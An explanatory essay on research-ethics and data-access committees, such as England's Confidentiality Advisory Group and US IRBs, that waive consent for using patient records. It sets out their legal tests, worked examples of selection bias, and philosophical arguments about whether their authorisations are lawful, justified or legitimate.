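# Can standing exemption committees legitimately authorize uses people never consented to?

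## What consent does and what exemption committees are

An exemption committee is a standing body that decides, or advises whoever decides, whether a particular use of people's information may go ahead without the consent it would normally need. Some can also allow researchers to expose people to a small risk without asking them first. Examples include England's Confidentiality Advisory Group, which considers requests to use patient records, and the ethics boards that review research at American universities and hospitals.

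Sometimes asking for consent would spoil the research. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* (Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian trial that compared two temperatures of dialysis fluid in 15,413 kidney patients at 84 centres. Both temperatures were low-risk variations on ordinary practice. The trial assigned whole centres to one temperature or the other, and seeking each patient's consent would have badly biased the comparison, so the researchers ran it under a waiver.

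### What consent does

People owe one another many duties of restraint, such as duties not to touch them, enter their homes or pass on their secrets. Consent releases a particular person from such a duty for a particular act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, Nir Eyal describes consent as one person agreeing to another's doing something to her, under a certain description of the act. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, calls consent valid when it releases the other party from the duty.

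Suppose a university team wants to know whether a common blood-pressure drug changes how long people live after bowel cancer. The team needs the hospital records of 40,000 patients, and it needs their NHS numbers and dates of birth to match those records to prescriptions from family doctors. One of the patients is a woman called Anna.

Under English common law, the hospital has a duty not to disclose what Anna told her doctors in confidence. The Health Research Authority, the public body that oversees health research in England, treats information as confidential patient information if it identifies the patient or is likely to, was given in circumstances that create an obligation of confidence, and conveys something about the patient's health or care. A rare diagnosis can identify someone without a name. The category also covers patients who have died, which matters for a cancer study.

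If Anna agrees, the hospital no longer wrongs her by sending her file to this team. It would still wrong her by sending it to an insurer, because she released it for only one purpose. If she refuses, sending her file to the team would wrong her even if the other 39,999 patients agreed.

A signature does not always achieve this. In one of Dougherty's cases, a patient who does not want to be sterile signs the form for prostate removal, and his physician operates without having told him that the surgery will make him sterile. In another, a physician gives a patient a sedative that dulls his concern about risk, and the patient then agrees to an operation. In a third, an officer threatens an innocent protester with prison unless he joins a research study, and the protester agrees. None of them gives valid consent, because the first lacked information, the second lacked capacity, and the protester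 was not free to refuse. Dougherty argues that whoever asks for consent has a duty to put the other person in a good enough position to decide, and that someone who breaks this duty cannot rely on the resulting consent.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand for her consent to be valid. Some require her to understand the purpose, the risks and the alternatives. Others ask only that the researcher take reasonable steps to explain those things and that the person grasp roughly what she is agreeing to. The dispute matters in practice because patients and research participants regularly misunderstand basic facts that researchers have told them. A tick-box letter to 40,000 cancer patients would be fairly cheap, but on the stricter view many of the ticks would not count as valid consent.

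### How a waiver differs from its neighbours

Siriwardana and colleagues define a consent waiver as a situation in which investigators need neither inform people nor ask their permission before including them. Their definition excludes emergency research, where doctors usually treat first and seek consent later. In English law, regulation 4 of the UK Government's *Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002* makes it lawful to do what is necessary for an approved use "despite any obligation of confidence" owed to the patient. The hospital therefore does not breach confidence in law. But Anna has not released the hospital from its obligation, and the waiver does not do so on her behalf, so the hospital may still wrong her. Much of the argument about whether exemption committees are legitimate depends on whether it does. A committee is legitimate if people should accept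 its decisions as binding even when they disagree.

The word "waiver" can mislead because in ordinary speech people waive their own rights, whereas a committee waives a protection that belongs to someone else. Eyal discusses patients who waive their own rights, for instance by asking a doctor to spare them the details.

**Implied consent** is real consent that a person expresses through conduct. A patient who sees the needle and holds out an arm has agreed to the blood test. The General Medical Council's *Confidentiality*, the professional guidance for doctors in the UK, accepts implied consent, under certain conditions, for sharing notes within a patient's own care and for local clinical audit. When Anna's family doctor refers her to a surgeon and sends her notes along, she doesn't need to sign a form. But nothing in her conduct refers to a university's study of blood-pressure drugs. Defenders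 of some policies, such as taking organs from the dead unless they had objected, stretch the idea into "presumed consent". Critics in Eyal's account call this a fiction, because silence expresses agreement only where a convention makes it do so. A more modest reading is that the person would have agreed if asked, but this is still a guess about Anna's answer. Australia's research guidelines make a similar guess a condition for waiving consent, since the committee must know of no likely reason why participants would have refused.

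A **proxy** speaks for one person. If Anna had dementia and lived in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) would let researchers seek consent from her "legally authorized representative", who would have to receive the same information as Anna and could refuse. If that were her daughter, she could consider what her mother would have wanted. An exemption committee doesn't know Anna, and it examines the study and decides once for all 40,000 patients.

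**An opt-out** is a registered refusal, and it often limits a waiver of consent. England's national data opt-out applies to every activity in the Health Research Authority's registers of approved uses unless the registers show that the authority has exempted it. If Anna has opted out and the cancer study has no exemption, the team must leave her out, but the waiver still covers patients who have not opted out. Some of those patients will have considered the question and others will never have heard of it, so their silence cannot be treated as consent. American rules protect a narrower kind of refusal. If researchers ask someone for "broad consent", an advance agreement to the storage and future research use of identifiable information or samples, and she declines, an ethics board cannot later waive consent for that use.

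**A finding that no review is needed** means that the consent requirement never applied. The federal exemption, as reproduced by the Social Security Administration, covers research on identifiable information that is already public. It also covers research in which the investigator records information so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, and does not contact or try to re-identify anyone. Hospitals are similarly free to release de-identified records for research under the American health-privacy law HIPAA, according to *Research*, guidance from the HHS Office for Civil Rights. If the cancer team had asked only for de-identified records, no committee would have weighed its aims against Anna's privacy, because on this view her privacy would not have been at stake.

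Ranieri, Stynes and Kennedy (2020), in *To CAG or not to CAG*, report that the Confidentiality Advisory Group does not tell researchers whether a study needs its approval. The applicant and the organisation holding the data must work it out, and when local bodies disagree, the researcher has no one to settle the matter. Ranieri and colleagues suspect that hospitals send some studies to the group unnecessarily because they worry about fines under data protection law.

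**A statute that removes the duty for everyone** eliminates most or all case-by-case judgment. The leading English example concerns cancer. Regulation 2 of the 2002 regulations allows organisations approved by the Secretary of State to process confidential information about people referred for cancer diagnosis or treatment, for purposes that include monitoring disease, auditing care, and doing research with ethics committee approval. Regulation 3 does the same for infectious disease and other public health risks.

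The legal basis for the national cancer registry has changed. According to Public Health England's *National Cancer Registration and Analysis Service (NCRAS)*, the registry collected data without consent under the statutory power, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group reviewed that support every year. On 1 October 2021 the government transferred the registry to another NHS body, as the UK Government's *Technical notice* (2021) announced, and the Secretary of State directed that body to run it. The direction now applies to NHS England. The registry therefore receives Anna's diagnosis because a minister has ordered the collection of this data. The university team that wants an identifiable copy still needs its own legal basis, and where it cannot get consent, it commonly applies to the committee.

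### The bodies and their powers

The committees differ in what they can set aside, and some of them do not formally decide anything.

| Body | What it can set aside | Decides or advises |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality Advisory Group (England and Wales) | The common-law duty of confidentiality, for medical purposes | Advises. The Health Research Authority decides on research, the Secretary of State on other uses, and NHS England on releases of its data |
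| Research ethics committees (UK) | Nothing in the law of confidentiality; they judge whether a study is ethical | Decide on ethics. In England and Wales the Health Research Authority cannot lift confidentiality for research without their approval |
| Institutional review boards, or IRBs (US) | Informed consent to research under federal rules, and patients' authorization under HIPAA | Decide |
| HIPAA privacy boards (US) | Patients' authorization for research use of their health information | Decide, though the hospital may still decline to release the records |
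| Public Benefit and Privacy Panel (Scotland) | The expectation of consent, for uses of NHS Scotland data | Decides, under delegated authority |
| Human research ethics committees (Australia) | Consent to research that uses personal information | Decide |
| Research ethics boards (Canada) | Prior consent to research, including research on data and tissue | Decide |
| Health data access bodies (EU) | No individual consent: EU law itself permits the reuse, subject to an opt-out | Decide whether to issue a permit |

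The gap between advising and deciding is narrower in England than the table suggests, because the decision-makers base their decisions on the group's advice. NHS England must also by law pay careful attention to that advice when it releases data. Doctors have little room to bypass the process. The common law permits disclosure in the public interest, but the General Medical Council tells doctors not to rely on that ground for a use that falls under the regulations and has no approval.

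NHS Scotland's *Guiding Principles and Policy for Decision Making* (2026) makes the panel the "final arbiter" of requests within its remit, but the chief executives who delegated that power remain legally accountable for the release of data. In England, the accountable minister or authority also makes the decision, on others' advice. NHS Scotland's *The Public Benefit and Privacy Panel for Health and Social Care* calls the panel "a patient advocacy panel", which is in some tension with its task of balancing patients' privacy against the duty of public bodies to make good use of the data. In Northern Ireland, a 2016 Act provides for a committee to authorise uses of confidential information where consent is not practicable and anonymised data is not enough.

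An American study of identifiable records may need two permissions, one under the research rules and another under HIPAA, and a single IRB can give both. Privacy boards exist because HIPAA applies to hospitals' records even when the research falls outside the federal rules on human subjects. The FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) also let IRBs waive or alter consent for clinical investigations under the agency's own rules, provided that they pose no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination.

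Similar powers exist well beyond these countries. Siriwardana and colleagues found 14 sets of guidelines in English that allow waivers outside emergencies: one international, one for the European Union and 12 national. The newest bodies with such powers are the European Union's health data access bodies, created by the European Health Data Space regulation of 2025. Most of the regulation's rules on secondary use, the reuse of health data for purposes such as research, start to apply in 2029. These bodies are a borderline case, because the legislature has already decided that the reuse needs no consent and they judge only whether an applicant qualifies.

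### Where the model came from

Exemption committees grew out of efforts to make consent compulsory. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and does not allow a board to waive it. In the United States, the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, led Congress in 1974 to require ethics boards for federally funded research on people. These boards were meant to enforce consent but later gained the authority to waive it.

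In England, exemption committees began with patient records. Some NHS work and medical research needed identifiable information when asking patients was impractical, so the Health and Social Care Act 2001 gave the Secretary of State a power to lift the duty of confidentiality for such uses. That power is now in section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which is why applicants speak of "section 251 support". The 2001 Act also provided for a Patient Information Advisory Group, which the minister had to consult before making regulations. The group advised on applications until 2008, a committee of the National Information Governance Board did so from 2009, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group took over in April 2013.

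On 10 June 2002, nine days after the regulations came into force, the MP Harry Cohen asked in Parliament how the government would tell patients about disclosures to cancer registries and about their right to object. Hazel Blears, the health minister who had signed the regulations, replied that data protection law already required NHS bodies to tell patients how their data was likely to be used (Hansard, 2002).

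## The tests a committee applies before setting consent aside

In March 2025, three members of the Confidentiality Advisory Group considered by correspondence a request from Cardiff University researchers, who wanted to know how geography, gender, language and social circumstances affect who takes up genetic testing. The researchers proposed to use the records of everyone referred to the All Wales Medical Genomics Service over 30 years, between 50,000 and 100,000 people, without asking for their consent. The Health Research Authority's *Minutes of the meeting of the Sub Committee* (2025) record what the group required before it advised in favour.

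### One application, step by step

The first test concerns purpose. Section 251 of the *National Health Service Act 2006* lets ministers make regulations about patient information only for medical purposes, and only to improve patient care or in the public interest. Medical purposes include preventative medicine, diagnosis, medical research, treatment and the management of health and social care services. The list is wide enough to cover a hospital auditing its waiting times, but not an insurer setting premiums. The UK Government's 2002 regulations list the circumstances in which approved work may go ahead, including linking records from several sources, studying where disease occurs, auditing NHS care, and finding patients to ask for their consent. The Cardiff study was medical research that linked records, so it passed easily.

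The second, harder test comes from section 251, under which regulations may not require the use of confidential patient information if it would be "reasonably practicable" to achieve the purpose in another way, taking account of cost and available technology. The Health Research Authority applies the same test to each research application. An applicant therefore has to show that neither asking patients for consent nor using data that do not identify them would be reasonably practicable.

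Cardiff's cohort went back three decades, and the researchers did not know how many of its members had died. Anonymous records would not have worked either, because the team wanted to match each genetics record to other health records in the SAIL Databank, a Welsh store of de-identified data, and matching requires a name, NHS number, date of birth and postcode. The team planned to open the records at the genomics service and split them into two files. One, with the identifiers, would go to an NHS body called Digital Health and Care Wales, which would turn each person's identifiers into an anonymous code. The other, without names, would go to SAIL. A third file, containing only codes, would let SAIL link the records. The researchers would breach confidence when they handled the names and passed them on, but the people analysing the linked data would see each person's neighbourhood but not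 their name.

Before members see an application, staff check that it states a medical purpose and explains why no practicable alternative exists. Anyone who wants to link to hospital or cancer registry data must also supply their correspondence asking the data holder about less intrusive methods, according to IRAS's *Preparing and submitting applications to the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG)*, the help pages of the online application system.

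The group then considers what the public thinks. In *Public involvement for CAG applicants*, updated in March 2026, the Health Research Authority tells researchers to ask people who resemble the patients whether they would accept the use of confidential information without consent for that project. Researchers have to report who took part and include the negative replies. The group found Cardiff's first attempt inadequate and told the team to consult lay people, people who had been through genetic testing (including some who tested negative) and relevant support groups. The team took a redrafted information sheet to a Women's Institute branch, whose members found it clear but had not come across data linkage. Four charities also responded.

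The group noticed that the team's account did not mention any discussion of using confidential records without consent, which is the question this step is meant to answer. It still advised support, on condition that the team raise the matter and report back at the first annual review. The researchers might already have opened the records by then, so the test did little to protect anyone in this case.

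The group was stricter about an Oxford application it considered the same month. Oxford wanted to use a bowel cancer registry, which grows by about 41,000 cases a year, for audit and service evaluation. The applicants had no full plan for telling patients because they were still negotiating with NHS England. The group advised the Secretary of State to support the work, but barred any data flow until it had approved the plan and the leaflets.

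Telling patients about the disclosure is a standard requirement. The Health Research Authority's *Guidance for CAG applicants* suggests using posters, letters, websites, the press and charities, on a scale that matches the disclosure. A data protection privacy notice is not enough. Cardiff had to rewrite its information sheet in plain English, translate it into Welsh, and give people two months to opt out.

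The group can support an application, ask for more information, defer it or reject it. In Cardiff's case it agreed that the minimum criteria "appeared to have been met". The Health Research Authority's 2019 decision procedure sets out what happens next for research. The authority's Director of Policy, or a senior delegate, receives the advice as a draft decision letter and has three working days to respond. An official who disagrees on grounds within the group's remit must send the matter back to the group, and if they still cannot agree, the authority publishes its reasons in the minutes. Applicants and third parties have 14 days to ask for a review. The group reconsiders first, then the official decides again, and the authority hears no further appeal. For third parties the 14 days start when the minutes are published, so a patient who objected to the Cardiff study would have had to follow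 the minutes to request a review in time.

Section 251 support gives permission, but the organisation holding the records can still refuse. The UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines* (2025) requires applicants to show that they have discussed all reasonable alternatives with the agency's data team, even when they already have this support.

Anyone who receives the information must remove unneeded identifiers where practical, restrict access, and review at least every 12 months whether they still need it. A breach can bring a civil penalty of up to £5,000. According to IRAS's *Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG)*, support covers only the precise details in the original application, so a new data source or a longer duration needs fresh approval. Data holders check these details. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2026), the record of a group that advises it on releasing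 data, describe a study that the public register listed as covering 500 people when the true figure was about 3,500. The group said no data should flow until the register was corrected.

### The faster route

Many applications raise questions that the group has already settled. The Health Research Authority's *Precedent set criteria and descriptions* lists these situations, which include screening records to find patients to invite to a study, using the records of people who have died, visiting a hospital to copy out de-identified data, and sending identifiers to NHS England to link two datasets. Most have an exit strategy, the point at which the team stops needing confidential information because it has obtained consent or removed the identifiers. For the hospital visits, about six months is normal.

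Members review these applications by email. The Health Research Authority's *Precedent Set Minutes 09 June 2023* (2023) list four applications, each with three reviewers. Nine members attended the full meeting recorded in its *Full CAG Minutes 22 September 2022* (2022). Applicants at a full meeting get 20 minutes for members' questions. The target is 30 days for email review and 60 for a full meeting.

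The faster route excludes applications that involve genetic information, prison populations, possible abuse, a new national database, transfer to an organisation with commercial purposes, or support with no end date. It also excludes applications to collect data on future patients without planning to ask them, since future patients are usually the easiest to ask. According to the Health Research Authority's *CAG precedent set review pathway*, reviewers also send an application to a full meeting if it proves more complex than it first seemed. The arrangement treats similar cases the same way and halves the target waiting time, but each new approval relies on a judgment that an earlier panel made about other patients.

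### The American criteria

American ethics boards apply a shorter list. Under 45 CFR 46.116(f), as O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*, set it out, a board may waive consent only if it finds all of the following:

1. The study poses "no more than minimal risk" to the people in it.
2. Researchers "could not practicably" do the work unless the board waives or alters consent as they ask.
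3. Where the study uses private information or biological samples that identify people, researchers could not practicably do it with material that does not identify them.
4. Waiving or altering consent will not "adversely affect the rights and welfare" of the people in the study.
5. Where appropriate, researchers will afterwards give those people, or their legally authorized representatives, "additional pertinent information".

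HIPAA sets separate criteria, at 45 CFR 164.512(i), which a board must apply before it waives the patient's authorization:

1. The use or disclosure involves no more than minimal risk to individuals' privacy. The board must find at least an adequate plan to protect the identifiers from improper use and disclosure. It must also find an adequate plan to destroy them at the earliest opportunity consistent with the research, unless there is a health or research justification for keeping them or the law requires it. Finally, it needs adequate written assurances that nobody will reuse or disclose the information, except as required by law, for authorized oversight of the study, or for other research that the rule permits.
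2. The research could not practicably be conducted without the waiver or alteration.
3. Researchers could not practicably do the study unless they could see and use the health information that HIPAA protects.

The only risk HIPAA's criteria cover is risk to privacy, and its list has no counterpart to the fourth and fifth research criteria. Neither list mentions the public interest. A board considers the importance of the knowledge a study may produce when it decides whether to approve the study, but it does not have to find the study especially valuable before it waives consent.

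The fourth criterion is the most open to dispute. O'Rourke and colleagues point out that some people think everyone has a right to decide whether to take part in research, and on that view no waiver could meet the criterion. The regulations do not specify when a waiver harms someone's rights, so each board decides for itself.

### What fourteen guidelines share

Siriwardana and colleagues found two conditions in all 14 sets of guidelines they compared. The research must not be feasible or practicable without the waiver, and it must pose no more than minimal risk. Twelve of the 14 define minimal risk, generally as a small probability and magnitude of harm.

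The guidelines agree only loosely on when a committee may set consent aside. Under Canada's, the committee considers whether prior consent would make it "impossible or impracticable" to answer the research question properly, given the study design. Japan's also allow a waiver where asking for consent would significantly undermine the value of the research. The UK's draft guidance for simple trials refers to a "disproportionate burden in terms of time and resources", which a researcher could show without showing that the study would fail. The European Union's rule covers only trials that allocate whole groups of patients to a medicine, and it lets researchers obtain consent "by simplified means".

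The guidelines differ on whether a waiver of consent requires the research to have social value. The international guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which works with the World Health Organization, make important social value a condition of the waiver, as do those of Canada, Singapore and Japan. Seven others, including the American rules, require it only of research in general, and three do not list it. Nine provide for telling people about the research afterwards. Canada, Japan and Ethiopia have provisions on approaching or informing the community beforehand. Only Australia's guidelines address money, requiring that commercial use not deprive participants of financial benefits they would be entitled to.

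### When "impracticable" only means expensive

Siriwardana and colleagues report a consensus that inconvenience alone does not justify a waiver. English law, however, names cost as a factor to weigh, and O'Rourke and colleagues imagine an American board that waives consent because the "cost and complexity" of asking are not reasonable.

Sometimes asking for consent would be easy but would defeat the study. Siriwardana and colleagues describe an American trial of reminders for bowel cancer screening with only 450 patients, all of whom researchers could have telephoned in a week or two. But a consent form about screening reminders would itself have reminded patients to get screened, so both groups in the trial would have received a reminder. With consent waived, the trial found that 82.2% of the patients who got the full set of letters, test kits and calls completed screening, against 37.3%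 of those who got usual care.

A proposed UK registry of thymic tumours, a rare cancer of the chest, is a more awkward case. Its organisers planned to ask new patients for consent and sought section 251 support only for people diagnosed since 2014, who numbered roughly 3,800 across the UK before Scotland and Northern Ireland were excluded. Only about a tenth had died, so the argument for not asking the rest has to depend on the effort of tracing them or on how much a small registry loses when people do not reply.

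If a study could seek consent and still produce a sound answer, expense alone is a weak ground for a waiver, because the question is then who should pay for seeking consent. A university with a £300,000 grant and a company with £30 million might want the same records and face the same postage bill. If a committee considers only whether the applicant can afford that bill, it will give the poorer applicant more freedom to use patients' confidential records without consent. It would do better to ask whether any reasonable funder would pay for the study with the cost of consent included.

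### An invented example: who is missing from the sample

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a disease register holds 400,000 people, of whom 140,000 have died and 40,000 cannot be traced. The team writes to the remaining 220,000, which costs £440,000 at £2 a letter, and 45% agree. That gives 99,000 people, about a quarter of the register.

A sample of 99,000 is enormous by the standards of medical research, and its size is not the problem. Suppose 10% of those who agreed had a serious complication, against 18% of everyone else, which is plausible because everyone else includes the dead. The true rate across the register is then about 16%, but the study reports 10%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points either way. The general rule is simple:

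error = (share missing) × (rate among those included − rate among those missing)

Here that is 0.7525 × (10 − 18), or about −6 percentage points. Writing to more people helps only if it changes who agrees.

Comparisons can also be biased if they include only people who agree to join. Suppose the team is studying whether a drug causes falls, and in fact it doesn't. Half of the 220,000 people take it, and 20% of each half have had a fall. Among people who don't take the drug, 45% agree to join whether or not they have fallen. Among those who do take it, people who have fallen suspect the drug and are keen to help, so 60% of them agree, compared with 41.25% of those who haven't fallen.

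| | Take the drug | Do not take it |
|---|---|---|
| People the team wrote to | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| Of these, had a fall | 22,000 (20%) | 22,000 (20%) |
| Agreed and had a fall | 13,200 | 9,900 |
| Agreed and had no fall | 36,300 | 39,600 |
| Falls among those who agreed | 26.7% | 20% |

The study would report that the drug raises the risk of a fall by a third. This would be wrong because people's willingness to agree depended on the drug and the fall together. If people who had fallen were equally willing to agree whether or not they took the drug, both percentages would be too high, but the odds ratio, a standard way of comparing two groups, would still be correct.

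*Exceptions to the rule of informed consent for research with an intervention* (Rebers, Aaronson and colleagues, 2016) gathered the reasons for waiving consent from 115 papers and found bias prominent among them. Some of the papers suggest that minority groups and unskilled workers consent less often, and that doctors may not invite patients they think less intelligent. The review does not measure the size of the bias, so a committee cannot use it to estimate how large the bias would be in a given study.

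A possible bias should not be enough for a waiver, because every study that asks for consent has one. In the invented case, the committee should want evidence that those who agree differ from the rest in a way relevant to the question, and that the difference is large compared with the effect the study is looking for. The team could write to 2,000 people first, and the register's staff could then compare those who agreed with those who did not and release only totals. If the two groups differ in known ways, such as age, the team may be able to correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of people.

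The case for a waiver is much stronger in a study of survival, because requiring consent would exclude all 140,000 people who died, and their deaths are what the team wants to measure. Relatives generally could not consent for them, since the Health Research Authority accepts consent from next of kin only if they are the legal personal representative. A committee might therefore waive consent for the dead and the untraceable but require it from the living. This is more respectful, but the dead would then make up half of the 279,000 people in the study, compared with 35% of the register. The team could correct for this by counting each person who consented as 2.2 people, but the result would be right only if the living people who consented resembled those who did not.

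Some of the 121,000 people who did not agree actively refused. Leaving them out may distort the result, but a committee that included them to avoid this would be using their refusal as a reason to override it.

### Whether minimal risk covers leaks and harm to groups

Section 251 has no minimal-risk threshold. In England, protection comes from the ethics committee's review, limits on use, and proof that each organisation meets NHS security standards. The two American lists do have a minimal-risk threshold, but it is not well suited to judging the risk of a records leak.

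Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of the whole register leaking during the study is one in 1,000. The risk looks small to each patient, perhaps smaller than the risk she already runs with her bank. But either nobody's diagnosis leaks or 400,000 people's diagnoses leak together, and a test applied to one subject at a time doesn't account for that. The comparison with daily life also makes the standard easier to meet the more often companies lose people's data. HIPAA partly avoids this by requiring plans to protect and destroy the identifiers, which a board can check more easily than a probability.

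The harm also varies from person to person. A leaked record of an abortion or an HIV test could end someone's marriage or get them fired, while a leaked record of a broken wrist is a nuisance. O'Rourke and colleagues note that boards judge a study before it begins, for its target population in general, so a study can qualify for a waiver and still raise serious concerns for particular people in it.

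Research can harm a group even if no data leaks. The Cardiff team planned to analyse genetic testing by area, language and social circumstances. If the analysis found low uptake among Welsh speakers in poor districts, the NHS might put a clinic there, or a newspaper might run a story calling the villages backward. Either would affect people whose records were never in the study. Under American rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying research knowledge, such as effects on public policy, as risks of the research. A board that follows these rules could therefore find the risk minimal without considering the newspaper story.

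In England, the concern can be raised through public involvement, because applicants have to consider whether different communities, such as rural or deprived ones, might see the use of their records differently. This requirement helps only when an application is needed. If the team had received the same records already anonymised, nobody would have had to apply to the group, and the findings about the villages would have been the same.

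### Who defines the public interest when a company profits

Section 251 defines medical purposes in detail but does not define the public interest, so the group has to decide what the phrase means case by case. Connected by Data's *How can we ensure public data is shared in the public interest?* describes the group's task as judging whether a project's public interest is sufficient to justify the breach of confidence. Members of the public share in that judgment. One of the three panel members on the Cardiff application was a lay member, and the Oxford panel had three lay members alongside a medical chair.

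A company might want 20 years of bowel cancer records to improve a blood test that it will sell to the NHS. The purpose is medical, and earlier diagnosis would save lives. One member might argue that profit is irrelevant, since drug companies profit from most useful medicines and patients benefit anyway. Another might reply that the patients are giving up something valuable, that the company could afford to ask them, and that the benefit is smaller if the NHS then has to pay a high price for the test. Both views are reasonable, and the statute doesn't settle the matter. The group can limit what the company does with the records, but section 251 gives it no power over the price of the test.

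In England, applications for commercial use go to a full meeting, which ensures a longer discussion but gives the committee no standard for deciding. The Australian condition is less protective than it sounds, because it covers only benefits to which participants "would be entitled", and patients rarely have a legal claim on a product that somebody developed from their records. In *Commercial or industrial use of mental health data for research*, a patient and public advisory group proposed a single secure website where people could choose which research uses of their NHS data to allow. Patients would then decide part of the question themselves, and a company would receive only the records of those willing to share them, which would leave gaps in the sample.

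## The difference between a lawful, a justified and a legitimate authorization

Whatever the Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on a company's request for 20 years of bowel cancer records, some patients will disagree. A patient who objects might mean one of three things, each of which needs its own reply: that the law does not allow the use, that the use is wrong even if the law allows it, or that the group had no right to decide.

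### Three questions

An authorization is lawful if a law in force permits the use and the right body took the right steps. Using Anna's hospital record therefore requires section 251 support or some other legal ground for setting aside the duty of confidence, and also a basis in data protection law. A lawyer can determine this from statutes and judgments without deciding whether the study is worth doing.

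An authorization is justified if the use is morally right, taking everything into account: what the study could find out, what the patients risk, whether the team could have answered its question less intrusively, and whether the use wrongs someone in a way that the benefits do not excuse. A committee tries to judge whether a use is justified, and it can be wrong however carefully it works.

An authorization is legitimate if the body that gave it had the right to decide. People who think the decision is mistaken then still have a reason to abide by it. That reason comes from who decided and how, so it would be just as strong if the decision had gone the other way. If the group rejects the cancer team's application, the team should not try to get the records from a sympathetic clerk. If the group supports it, Anna can write to her MP, ask for a review or go to court, but until one of those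 succeeds she has reason to accept that the study goes ahead.

A committee's right to decide has limits. If it approved publishing the names of everyone in Leeds who has HIV, its decision would bind no one. A committee can also have the right to decide and still decide wrongly, and a hospital that followed a legitimate but mistaken decision may still owe Anna an apology.

The philosopher A. John Simmons made a similar distinction for governments in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999). Showing that an institution does good does not show that it has a right to direct particular people. A dentist may run the best practice in town and still have no right to bill someone who never became a patient. Much of the defence of exemption committees consists of evidence that the research they allow saves lives. That evidence bears on whether the committees are justified, but it does not explain why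 they would have the right to decide.

Public acceptance is a matter of fact that surveys can measure. Sociologists following Max Weber often call a body legitimate when people believe it is. This usage causes confusion, because people can accept a committee that has no right to decide, or reject one that does. They can also "accept" a practice only in the sense that they don't object to it because they have never heard of it.

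### Three cases that pull the questions apart

In an imaginary teaching hospital, a retired judge, a ward sister, a statistician and a former bowel cancer patient meet every month to review research requests. No minister or hospital board appointed them, but friends in the records department send them the requests and follow their advice. They read every protocol, telephone the applicants and turn down about a third, and an expert looking back would agree with nearly all their decisions. Many of the uses they approve are therefore justified. Their approval doesn't make any of these uses lawful, because they have no power to set aside a duty of confidence. Nor does it make them legitimate, and a researcher they reject could fairly ask what right they have to decide.

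Suppose a minister appoints a committee's members under an Act of Parliament, and the committee spends four minutes on each application and supports Anna's study after reading only the title. The study happens to be excellent, so the use is justified, though only by luck. A court might quash the decision if it found that the members had ignored something they had to consider, but the hospital can act on it until somebody brings a case. Whether the decision is legitimate is harder to say. An umpire who makes one lazy call is still the umpire, and the players should carry on, but one who never watches the ball has stopped doing the job that gave her calls their standing. Similarly, a committee can keep its legitimacy after one careless afternoon, but if it is careless month after month, people have less and less reason to accept its decisions, even if its paperwork is in order.

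In the third case, a hospital gives a software firm the records of 200,000 patients so that a program can look for signs of cancer that doctors missed. The hospital does not apply to a committee for support. The program finds 60 early tumours, and in a local poll 85% of people approve. The use is popular and may be justified, but it broke the law, and nobody with the right to decide on it did so. The 85% can forgive the hospital for using their own records, but not on behalf of the other 15%, who would number 30,000 if the patients hold the same views as the people polled.

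### Where a right to decide could come from

The most familiar argument for a committee's legitimacy is delegation. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature gives a body a task, and the body's decisions carry the legislature's authority as far as the task extends. Richard Stewart's *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975) described the agency in this picture as a "transmission belt" that carries the legislature's choices to particular cases. England's system fits fairly well, since Parliament passed section 251 and ministers made regulations under it. American ethics boards fit less well, because federal rules set the criteria but the university or hospital usually picks the members.

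The main weakness, as Stewart himself argues, is that legislatures write vague words, often because their members could not agree on precise ones, and leave the agency to make the choice they avoided. Because section 251 does not define the public interest, the Confidentiality Advisory Group has no decision by Parliament to carry out when it weighs a company's profit.

Fair procedure is the answer that the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed for a body with no electoral mandate at all. Their *Limits to Health Care* (1997) deals with American insurers that refuse to pay for some treatments. People disagree deeply about which treatments deserve the money, and no shared principle settles the matter, so Daniels and Sabin asked what would make a refusal one that patients should accept. They called their answer accountability for reasonableness, and it has four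 conditions:

1. The body makes its decisions public, along with the reasons for them.
2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would agree are relevant, even if they would weigh them differently.
3. People can challenge a decision, and the body can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Someone enforces the first three conditions.

A committee considering the company's blood test could properly cite earlier diagnosis or the price the NHS will pay, but not the company's sponsorship of the chair's research. The conditions would prevent many bad decisions, but they apply to a body that already holds power and do not explain why it holds that power. The four friends in the borrowed room could publish their minutes, stick to relevant reasons and hear appeals, and they would still have no authority to decide. Appeals are also harder to rely on outside insurance. An insurer's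 patient learns of a refusal because the treatment does not arrive, whereas a patient whose record goes to a research team without her consent may notice nothing and so have no reason to appeal.

Since 2004, when the model Naomi Campbell won a case over a newspaper's report of her drug treatment, English courts have asked whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. In *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data* (2019), Mark Taylor, a legal scholar who has chaired the Confidentiality Advisory Group, and the philosopher James Wilson argue that a disclosure in line with a patient's reasonable expectations may not breach confidence at all, so doctors need not rely on a strained idea of implied consent. On this approach, a committee earns acceptance by keeping to uses that patients could foresee and would have reason to accept. In *Public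 Interest, Health Research and Data Protection Law* (2020), Taylor and Tess Whitton use a related argument about the public interest to conclude that researchers should seek consent wherever it is practicable and respect objections in almost all circumstances. The National Data Guardian (2022), the independent office-holder who advises on patient confidentiality in England, also grouped reasonable expectations with transparency and "the importance of no surprises" in evidence to a parliamentary inquiry.

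The weakness of relying on reasonable expectations is that institutions shape what people expect. If a health service put up enough posters about selling records, its patients would eventually expect it to sell them. Somebody must therefore judge which expectations are reasonable, which brings back the problem of who decides. Expectations also concern uses, and may not extend to who should authorize them. Anna may fully expect cancer researchers to see her file without having any view on which body should let them.

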